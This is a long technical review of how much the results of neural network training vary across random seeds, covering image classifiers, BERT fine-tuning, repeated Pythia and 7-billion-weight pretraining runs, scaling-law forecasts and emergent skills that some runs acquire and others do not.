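1. Consider the inputs that a share q of runs label positive. By calibration, a share q of them are positive, and a run gets each of these wrong with probability 1 − q. The rest are negative, and a run gets each of those wrong with probability q. The average error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
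2. Whatever an input's true class, runs split on it in the proportions q and 1 − q, so the variance of the error on that input is q(1 − q). This is half the average error.
3. Averaging over all inputs, the variance per input is half the error rate. If true accuracy hardly differs between runs, then on a test set of n examples

variance of test accuracy ≈ error rate / (2n)

With a 5% error rate and 10,000 examples, the variance is 0.05/20,000, and the standard deviation is 0.16 points. The usual binomial formula for the variance, error × (1 − error)/n, gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points. This is too high because the formula treats every example as equally difficult. Nearly every run gets the easy examples right, so they add almost nothing to the variation between runs. The binomial formula is correct for estimating how far one model's test score may lie from its true accuracy.

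Jordan tested the new formula on 511 two-class problems, which he made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups in every possible way. The formula's predictions explained 99.6% of the differences in spread between problems, and their mean squared error was about 70 times smaller than the binomial formula's. All 511 problems use the same images, so they test the formula much less broadly than 511 problems with different images would.

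With more than two classes, calibration gives only a minimum for the variance, error/(nk), where k is the number of classes. For the ten-class runs, this minimum corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07 points, roughly half the measured 0.149. The error rate alone doesn't determine the spread. Jordan tested two changes to the CIFAR-10 recipe, removing 80% of the training images or turning off augmentation. Both versions averaged 87.5% accuracy, but the one without augmentation had 3.5 times the variance.

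Calibration has been observed in neural networks, but nobody has explained why it occurs. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more. It worsened further on CINIC-10, which adds pictures from another source. Checking calibration on new data also requires correct labels. The formula is therefore safest for data like the training data, on which runs mostly agree.

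Two runs are enough for a quick check of calibration. If a recipe is calibrated, two models disagree on a share 2q(1 − q) of inputs on average, which equals the error rate. The image classifiers from earlier experiments come close to this. For example, the CPU runs of Bhojanapalli and colleagues disagreed on 8.0% of images and had an error rate of about 8.3%.

A more serious limit is that calibration gives no information about the real spread between runs, as Jordan (2024) points out in the published version of the study. Suppose 10% of inputs are ambiguous, half of them positive and half negative. Half of all runs get every ambiguous input right, the other half get every one wrong, and all runs are right about everything else. Each ambiguous input is then labeled positive by half of the runs, and half of those inputs are positive, so calibration is perfect. Yet half the models have an accuracy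 of 100% and the rest 90%. On 10,000 examples, the formula would forecast a spread of 0.16 percentage points, while the real spread is 5 points. A developer with a single run can forecast the test-set noise, but still has to assume that the real differences between runs are small.

### Recipes whose runs really differ

That assumption fails for some training recipes. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task that involves judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. Earlier researchers had found both models unstable, and the spread in test scores seemed consistent with that finding, with standard deviations of 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large.

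Test-set noise was about 0.8 points for both models, as expected with only 1,725 test examples. With that noise subtracted, the real spread was 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. Real differences between runs thus accounted for about 7% of BERT-base's variance and 86% of BERT-large's.

For BERT-base, the 15% of runs with the highest scores on a separate validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so choosing among runs is a waste of effort. For BERT-large, whose accuracy could vary by more than 15 points, runs that did well on one set also tended to do well on the other, so it makes sense to train several times and keep the best model. Jordan did not investigate why the larger model was less stable. To make training more stable, other researchers have suggested raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer at a lower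 rate.

A learning rate that is too high also makes runs differ more. In 1,000 runs of the CIFAR-10 recipe at each of 13 learning rates, a rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the lowest variance. Doubling it to 1.0 raised the spread on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points but increased the real variance fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the highest one that doesn't cause large real differences between runs.

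This result fits poorly with the suggestion, from the work on ergodic training, that a higher learning rate makes the averages of different runs agree better, but it doesn't strictly contradict it. Jordan's recipe lowers the rate to zero by the end of training, so runs that reached different regions while the rate was high may have stayed there as it fell.

### Test data unlike the training data

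For safety, the most important exception is data that differ from the training set. Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet models averaged 71.0% accuracy on the standard validation set, and he also tested them on four other image collections.

| Test set | Contents | Estimated spread in true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Photographs like those in training | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | A new collection meant to match the original | 0.071 points |
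| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 0.257 points |

The true variance in accuracy on drawings is 57 times that on ordinary photographs. A set of 50 runs will usually include two whose true accuracies on drawings differ by more than a percentage point, and accuracy on photographs is almost no help in identifying them. Runs that did well on ImageNet-Sketch also tended to do well on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like images, but accuracy on one explained only 14% of the variance in the other. For all other pairs of test sets, the figure was below 1%. Models seem to differ in particular abilities, such as recognising line drawings, rather than in general quality.

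Runs can vary far more on language tasks than a standard deviation of a quarter of a point. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, the task on which Juneja and colleagues found two clusters of models. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test pairs, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on trick pairs that swap subject and object.

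The swapped pairs all test for the same word-matching shortcut. A model that relies on it gets nearly all of them wrong, so its errors on the pairs are far from independent. ImageNet-Sketch covers a thousand categories, and a weakness in one may not affect the others. This probably explains much of the difference in size between the two results.

These models also fail the calibration check. On average, two models disagreed on 6.9% of the ordinary test pairs, but their error rate was about 16%. All 100 models got 526 of the 9,815 pairs wrong, though some of those pairs seem to have incorrect labels. The models were also fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network and probably share its weaknesses. Low disagreement between fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate.

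More recent systems show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes a language model adapted to speech recognition six times, each with a different random seed. The six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training, but by as much as 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. With three seeds and a decoder four times as large, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Six seeds are too few to estimate the spread well, but enough to show that close agreement on familiar data doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere.

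### Outcomes other than accuracy

Only small networks are practical to train 60,000 times, and Jordan's just classify images. The text models are larger, but they too choose from a short list of answers. Models with the same accuracy can also differ in how confident they are, so Banerjee and colleagues compare the whole distribution of a model's outputs instead.

In other kinds of training, much more of the spread comes from real differences between the trained models. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning to solve small grid-world puzzles. Testing each agent three times instead of once reduces the seeds needed for a comparison only from 43 to 36, which implies that about three quarters of the variance comes from training rather than testing.

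*The FID Lottery* (2026) measures how much the random seed affects the training time an image generator needs to reach a given FID, a standard score that compares generated pictures with real ones. For the largest model tested, the luckiest seed took 1 million steps to reach the score that the unluckiest reached after 2 million, a ratio of 2. For smaller versions, the ratio was as low as 1.25. These ratios compare the two extremes, so a typical pair of runs would differ by less.

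In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) challenge the idea that Jordan's result applies to other properties of a classifier. They trained ten small ResNets on the MNIST digits. For each model and each of 100 test images, they used a program to try to prove that no pixel change smaller than a set limit could alter the model's answer. A model's certified robustness is the share of images with such a proof.

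The ten models' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but their certified robustness had a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Test-set noise can't explain the spread in robustness, because with 100 images and independent outcomes it would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. Le and Cao repeated Jordan's split test on two halves of 50 images and found a correlation of at least 0.966 between the models' robustness on each half, compared with 0.031 for accuracy in Jordan's study.

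The comparison with accuracy is somewhat unfair, because Le and Cao stopped training each model when it reached 99.4%, so the accuracies were bound to be close. The spread in robustness also depends heavily on the chosen limit. Raising the limit from 0.006 to 0.008 lowered the average robustness from 81.6% to 22.3%, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points at a limit of 0.007 therefore corresponds to models that differ by roughly 14% in the size of the change they withstand. This moderate difference produces a very large spread in robustness because the test is pass-or-fail and the limit is near the critical point.

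Their second experiment, on detecting frost in pictures of Mars, is less convincing. At five of the six limits they tried, the spread in robustness was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, barely more than independent outcomes could produce, and the correlation between the two halves was as low as 0.31. The spread reached 11.8 points only at the largest limit. The experiment used ten models and 100 images, which is too few to tell how much of the frost result is real.

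## Repeated pre-training of language models

Pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text, takes far longer than training a small image classifier, and few teams do it twice with the same recipe. A standard estimate is that it takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. By that estimate, ten runs of a model with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each take about as much computation as one run of a model with 25 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, and most developers would rather have the bigger model. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web text, measures the variation between seeds only for its smallest models and describes this as common practice.

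*The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 copies of BERT, each pre-trained from scratch with a different seed. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with the 7-billion-weight architecture of Meta's Llama 2. These are apparently the largest models with that many published repeats. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides the most detailed record. For it, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added nine runs to the existing one for each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models.

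### Fifty Pythia runs

The PolyPythias models have between 14 million and 410 million weights. Every run covers the same 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, and the seed determines the starting weights and how the software packs documents into batches. PolyPythias includes copies of each model saved at 154 points during training.

Runs of the same size generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and learned on a similar timetable. Models of every size began to do better than guessing after about 1,000 steps. By step 10,000, their internal representations in most cases held nearly as much linguistic information, such as parts of speech, as they did at the end of training. Some individual skills appear much more abruptly in these models. Three measures of the representations changed in nearly the same way across model sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99, although curves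 that all change quickly and then flatten would correlate well anyway.

The individual answers were much less alike. van der Wal and colleagues compared them using Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means two models always give the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. For models trained with different seeds, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because all the models were choosing the same wrong answers. It then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of questions.

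Average accuracy can still be steady if the disagreements cancel out, as they did in the image classifiers. On a test of 2,000 such questions, the two models would disagree on 750, but their scores would typically differ by at most about 1.4 percentage points if the disagreements were independent.

Measures of gender bias varied more between seeds. The team suspects that the tests are unreliable and that the models' biases differ less than their scores do. They may be right, but they did not separate test noise from real differences, which Jordan did for accuracy.

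### Two runs that went wrong

Two of the 50 runs were outliers: seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, which has 410 million weights. Both had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss, and their accuracy dropped. None of the 40 runs of smaller models was an outlier by the same test. The estimated failure rate for the largest model is 20% (two of ten runs), with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%.

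Van der Wal and colleagues looked for early signs of instability by computing summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance. They then fitted a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two unstable runs entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth and later returned to the first. These runs deviated from the normal sequence long before their test scores got worse.

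A regression on the time each run spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the ten largest models. It assigned −2.80 to seed 4, −0.57 to seed 3 and between 0.29 and 0.49 to the others, so it mostly separated one very bad run from the rest. It also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict reliably, by which time a developer would save little by stopping the run.

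### Where the predictions diverge

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these probabilities between seeds, using five of the ten PolyPythias runs at each size. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(s) × log [p(s) / q(s)]

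where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to token s, and the sum covers all tokens. It is zero when the models agree exactly. If one model gives two tokens 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.74 bits. The team averaged it over pairs of runs and 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, and the divergence hardly changes.
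2. From step 16 to 256, the models learn how common each token is, whatever the context. These frequencies are the same for every seed, so the runs become more alike.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000, the models begin to use context, each in its own way, and the runs diverge sharply.
4. After that, the runs slowly become more alike again. This phase begins as the models get better at using earlier parts of a long text.

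The loss fell throughout, even during the third phase. Models can therefore all become better at predicting text while becoming less like each other.

Runs of larger models converged again faster in the last phase. Runs of the smallest models barely did, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3, one of the two runs that went wrong, so they may have overstated the final divergence at the largest size. The rising learning rate in the early steps may have affected the timing of the first phases.

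Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more after training than before. A developer may therefore be able to forecast the average loss but have little idea which names or unusual facts a particular run will handle well, much as in the earlier example with 1,000 clusters.

### Ten runs with 7 billion weights

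Madaan and colleagues varied only the starting weights and kept the data order fixed. After 210 billion tokens, their ten models had these scores:

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 points |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 points |
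| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 points |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 points |

For HellaSwag, the mean score is an excellent forecast of a single run's score. No value in a set of ten can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so all ten models must have scored within about 0.35 points of it. The usual error bar for one model's score, which depends on the number of questions, was ±0.93 points. As with the image classifiers, that error bar is too wide for comparing seeds.

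Scores vary more on short tests, but the answer format also affects the variation. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, models that had to choose a letter from A to D scored 25.9%, barely above guessing, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. Comparing the probabilities of the full answers instead raised the score to 37.5% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.12 points. Perhaps a model that can't yet do the task tends to choose one particular letter, which depends on the seed.

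Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. About 35% of the time, a fault that affects one run in ten would not appear in any of the ten runs.

### Seed noise and the choice between recipes

Developers often use small runs to choose between recipes, and whether the seed matters then depends on how large the real difference is. Suppose recipe A is better than recipe B by d points on average, and runs of either have a standard deviation of σ. If a developer trains m models with each and picks the recipe with the higher average, the probability of choosing the wrong one is

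Φ(−d√m / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = σ = 1 point, a single pair of runs gives the wrong answer 24% of the time, and three pairs 11%. With σ at 0.12 points, as on HellaSwag, one pair is practically always enough.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small models predict which collection of text will produce the better large model. The team trained 1,050 models on 25 collections, at 14 sizes and with three seeds, which took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. In about 80% of pairs, the collection that did better at 150 million weights also did better at a billion. Some of the errors were probably unavoidable, because the ranking at a billion weights was based on averages of only three runs.

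They report that the standard deviation between runs of models with a billion weights was as high as 2 points for some data recipes. But an estimate from three runs is very noisy. Even if all 25 recipes had the same true standard deviation, the largest of the 25 estimates would typically be about twice that value. A typical standard deviation of about one point would therefore fit the report equally well.

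Random variation between seeds can hide a real improvement. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds, even when the data order was fixed. The gains from Canon layers, a proposed addition to the architecture, were generally smaller than this variation. Its sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), used at least ten times as many tokens and better data. Canon layers then added 0.8 to 1.5 points to a benchmark average, and standard models with them did better than those without them in every matched comparison.

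In other cases, five seeds are enough to show which method is better. *ReScraper* compared two ways of cleaning data by training models with 400 million weights, using five seeds for each method. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and every run with the first method scored higher than every run with the second.

Two studies differ on how much results vary between runs of "pre-pretraining", in which a model briefly trains on an artificial language before it sees real text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found unexpectedly high variance across three runs of each setup, both in models with 154 million weights and in larger ones. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the effect on each category of downstream task had the same sign in all three seeds at 3 billion weights. But the effect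 on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so its sign depended on the seed.

### From small runs to larger ones

Forecasts for larger models usually rely on a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of smaller models. The best-known version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data.

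*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to models with up to 983 million weights and used it to forecast the losses of models with 1.7 billion. The typical error was 0.0174. A newer formula, which lets the benefit of extra data depend on the size of the model, reduced the error to 0.0056. The losses of five runs of the smallest model with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0027. If seed noise is similar at 1.7 billion weights, it explains only about a quarter of the squared error of the better forecast and affected the error less than the choice of formula did.

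Some noise of this size remains even with a fixed seed. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated several runs with nominally the same seed, and their losses differed by up to 0.0029.

Longer extrapolations can also work. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, which reproduces the open project Marin's description of its models, the Marin team forecast the final loss of a run with 25 billion weights to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the run's compute. For a loss of around 2.25, this would be an error of 0.0045, not much more than the seed noise in small models. With only one large run, nobody can tell how much of the error was due to chance.

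Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that the whole course of training can be predictable. They trained models with 10 to 80 million weights on chess games and computer-generated images, and rescaled each loss curve:

rescaled loss = (current loss − L₀) / (final loss − L₀)

Here L₀ is the estimated loss that no amount of compute would remove. When each model trained for the length that makes best use of its compute, the rescaled curves for all model sizes nearly coincided. As the learning rate fell towards zero, the rescaled curves differed less between model sizes than the original curves differed between random seeds at a single size.

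This does not mean that a developer could forecast a run more precisely than the seed noise allows, because dividing by a run's own final loss removes most of that run's random variation and forces every curve to end at 1. A developer still needs a scaling law to forecast the final loss before a run starts. The shared curve is more useful once the run is under way. If the curve is at 1.2 at some point and the run's loss is then 0.60 above L₀, the run should finish about 0.50 above L₀.

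Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same regularity in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. It appeared only when models of every size used the same number of tokens per weight, the same learning rate schedule and a matching optimiser setting. In one run with 1.8 billion weights, a departure from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault well before the ordinary loss curve began to rise.

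Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss. *Signal and Noise* used models with up to a billion weights to predict the accuracy of one with 13 billion. The relative error was 1.4% on HellaSwag but 38.6% on GSM8K. Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers reduced the GSM8K error to 5.9% and gave better forecasts on 73% of the 30 benchmarks.

The team also trained 20 models with a billion weights, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that fluctuated more near the end of a single run also tended to vary more between seeds (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). This supports using the fluctuation to rank benchmarks by noise, but it doesn't show that the fluctuation is as large as the variation between seeds.

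### The largest models

As of December 2026, no public study is known to have repeated a frontier-scale run many times, so any estimate of how much the results of such runs vary is inferred from smaller runs.

There are some reasons to expect a small spread in ordinary test scores. The larger Pythia models came closer together late in training. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that, as model size rose from 1.34 billion to 3.33 billion weights, the standard deviation across three training seeds fell from 0.56 to 0.03 points for one source of text and from 0.41 to 0.09 for another. However, drawing different random samples of training documents from the second source still produced a standard deviation of 0.45 points at the larger size. Scores may therefore vary much more when the documents are also chosen at random than when only the training seed changes.

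The loss spikes are a reason for caution, since in PolyPythias they affected only the largest models. Bergsma and colleagues point out that engineers watch for spikes in big runs and must judge whether to rewind or restart. Such interventions probably make the finished models more alike than they would be if the runs were left alone. But they also make human judgement part of the training procedure, and none of the repeated small runs measures how much that judgement varies.

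## Skills that some runs acquire and others do not

Two runs with nearly the same benchmark average may have different skills, because the average combines many. Research on skills that appear suddenly first looked at model size rather than chance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion weights, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion.

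*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes most such jumps to how researchers score answers. If an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability q, it gets the whole answer right with probability about q^L. For five tokens, a steady improvement in q from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 59%, with most of the gain near the end. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3's arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with model size. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The paper does not rule out real jumps.

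The curves in this dispute plot one model at each size, so they can't show what a second run of the same recipe would have scored.

### Hundreds of seeds on counting and addition

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeatedly trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on one of two tasks. One task was to count from one number to another, and the other was to add two long numbers and write the answer's digits in reverse order. At each model size, the team trained 250 models to count and 200 to add. The models trained on counts of up to 30 numbers and additions of up to 35 digits. They were then tested on counts of 60 numbers and additions of 40 digits, which a model should manage if it has learned the general procedure.

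At many sizes the scores were bimodal, with one cluster of models that handled the longer problems and another that mostly failed. When the team plotted accuracy against model size separately for each seed, the curve jumped suddenly for some seeds and rose almost in a straight line for others, although the data and settings were the same. A seed produces unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws. It jumps where the model at one size falls in the low cluster and the model at the next size falls in the high one.

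If p is the probability that a run succeeds, the average over many runs is

mean = p × success level + (1 − p) × failure level

Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%. The standard deviation between runs is then 85 × √(p(1 − p)) points.

| Probability of success | Mean score | Most common result | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.5% | 5% | 26 points |
| 0.4 | 39% | 5% | 42 points |
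| 0.6 | 56% | 90% | 42 points |
| 0.9 | 81.5% | 90% | 26 points |

As p rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the mean score rises from 39% to 56%, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Suppose that many teams each train one model at each of five sizes, where p is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With only one run per size, no team will see the steady rise in p. About 57% of the teams will see a single clean jump in the score, at sizes that differ from team to team, and another 41% will see the score fall at least once as the models get bigger.

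The addition models behaved in much the same way. The most common score rose sharply at a certain width or depth. The overall mean, the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs changed gradually, except between two and three layers.

The two parts of the formula can also change independently. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), an early version of the work, reported that extra layers mainly raised the probability of success, while extra width raised the level that successful runs reached. In the later counting experiments, widening a four-layer model first lowered the mean score and then raised it. The average among runs that scored above 50% rose throughout, so the dip came from a lower probability of success and not from successful runs counting worse.

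The probability that a run succeeds starts to rise only once models reach a certain size. Single-layer counting models scored almost perfectly on the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed on longer counts, whatever their width. For addition, very successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. Most three-layer runs still failed, so a curve drawn from one run per size would usually place the threshold at a larger size.

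### Why the probability is easier to forecast than a run

The probability p that a run acquires the skill depends on the training recipe, and we can estimate it by repeating the run. With m independent runs, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/m), which is 3.5 percentage points for 200 runs and p = 0.5. If p changes gradually with model size, estimates at several small sizes also give some idea of p at the next larger size.

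More data does not improve predictions of a single run in the same way. Someone who knows that p is 0.6 and predicts success will still be wrong 40% of the time, and no run scores close to the mean of 56%. The most useful forecast for the next run is therefore p, together with the two score levels.

Even this forecast requires some successful runs. Below the minimum capacity all runs fail, and they look the same whether half the runs at the next size up will succeed or none will. Zhao and colleagues describe how p changed across the sizes they trained (at most eight per series), but they did not test a forecast for a new size.

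The runs also have to be independent. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, trained small transformers to recall which value belonged to which name in a list. Across 24 seeds, the variance in success rates was nine times what independent coin flips would produce. Runs that share a seed apparently tend to succeed or fail together, even when other settings differ. Pooling such runs and using the formula above would give an error estimate about a third of the correct size.

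### Eighty versions of one language model

Pre-training a large language model 80 times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it. They took Qwen2.5, an open model with half a billion weights, and reset the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then continued training the whole model on mixes of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different sets of random weights for each mix.

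| Share of MMLU questions in the data | MMLU accuracy across the 80 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | Around 25% or more for all |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near 0% means that a model rarely gave a valid answer. The two clusters differ mostly in whether the models can answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much smaller skill than knowing the subjects. Models that scored above 25% had also recovered some of the original model's knowledge. When the team repeated the 10% mix with a version of Qwen2.5 three times as large, all the models scored around 25% or higher. The larger version did split into clusters when the data contained fewer MMLU questions.

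This procedure is only a rough substitute for independent pre-training. All 80 models inherited their other layers from the same original run, so real runs, in which those layers would also differ, could vary more. But the models also had to relearn a format that the original already knew, using little data and starting with random weights in their last layers. This doesn't happen in ordinary pre-training, and it may make failure more common. The experiment shows that a real language model can be close enough to a threshold for chance to determine the outcome, but its 10% mix is weak evidence of where such thresholds lie in pre-training.

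### Whether the clusters come from the scoring

Exact-match accuracy is just the kind of score that Schaeffer and colleagues distrust. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the addition and counting models by

error = average over test sequences of the largest loss on any one token

This error changes continuously with the model's probabilities, so it has no threshold. The addition models still formed two clusters. The failed runs in the counting task were more spread out, but they still produced a visible bump at the size where a quarter of runs failed.

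For the Qwen2.5 models, the team applied Hartigan's dip test to the ordinary loss on MMLU answers. The test measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the closest single-peaked one. With the 10% mix, a gap as large as the one observed would arise less than once in a thousand times if there were only one peak. The general language-modelling loss of 80 models, by contrast, had one smooth peak. With the 5% mix, the MMLU loss showed clusters even among models that all scored near 0% accuracy.

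A continuous measure can still be steep, and a steep measure can turn a single broad peak in the distribution of results across runs into two. For example, modest differences between image classifiers produced an enormous spread in their certified-robustness scores. The largest loss on any token is also fairly sensitive, since one bad token determines it. The ordinary loss on MMLU is less open to this objection, and scoring can only magnify existing differences between runs.

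There is separate evidence that continuous measures do not always smooth out jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models saved at different points in training and finds that scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test start to improve only when the pre-training loss falls below a certain level. This was true of accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score (a squared error in the probabilities). But Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved even in models whose accuracy was still near chance. Only some jumps, then, seem to result from the choice of score, so each skill has to be checked separately.

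### Learning where to look

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for the randomness. Each attention head in a transformer determines how much the processing of one token draws on each earlier token. Many skills need a sparse attention pattern, which puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens. To complete the second copy of a repeated string, for instance, a model has to find the right place in the first copy. Baherwani and colleagues argue that finding the pattern is the slow and random part of learning, and that the skill appears as soon as the model has found it.

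The researchers' main evidence comes from the ten PolyPythias runs at each model size. They gave each model a string followed by the same string without its last token. A model had the skill if it ranked the missing token first at the end of training. They then searched the model's saved copies for the earliest one that did.

Some of the smaller models never learned to complete the string, but all ten runs with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did. The successful runs learned it at widely varying times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The team found similar patterns when models had to repeat a word fragment from earlier in the text, continue a numbered list or work out which of two people in a sentence received something.

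To test whether attention was responsible, they used a technique called patching:

1. Take the first saved copy of a model that has the skill, and the copy just before it.
2. Run the later copy on the example and record the attention pattern of every head.
3. Run the earlier copy with one head's pattern replaced by the later one, and measure how much the probability of the correct token rises. Repeat for every head.
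4. Replace the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once.

Replacing the 16 patterns restored most of the earlier copy's missing performance, although its weights were unchanged. In the string task, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy. No single head explained the jump.

The team chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same example they then used for the demonstration, so some improvement was bound to appear. The size of the recovery still shows that the earlier copy could already use the right information when given it. The heads also carried over to other examples to some extent. In the largest models, the top 16 heads for two examples of the string task had about six in common on average, compared with one or two for randomly chosen heads.

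However, different examples of the same task became solvable at different times in the same run. The sudden jumps therefore occur on individual examples, and a score averaged over many examples could rise more gradually.

### What makes a pattern hard to find

Nobody knows the correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks for which it is known. In the first, the model receives 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time the model learned to compute another output bit. Runs with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

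Adding a bonus to the attention on the correct input bits let the model learn the whole task almost at once. Without the bonus, doubling the input to 32 bits made nearly every version of the task unlearnable within 10,000 steps. The exceptions used only one input bit or all of them.

In the second task, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Although the rule is local, the flat period was longer for longer rows, and with 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the flat period lasted about 100 steps at every length. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) shows mathematically that, in a simplified transformer, longer sequences and inputs with more dimensions both lengthen the initial flat period.

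More attention heads reduced the loss in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning the pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn it. Similarly, extra hidden units made success much more likely in the XOR example. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) studied a related problem, in which a network must learn which few input bits determine the answer, and found across about 200,000 training runs that wider networks were more likely to succeed.

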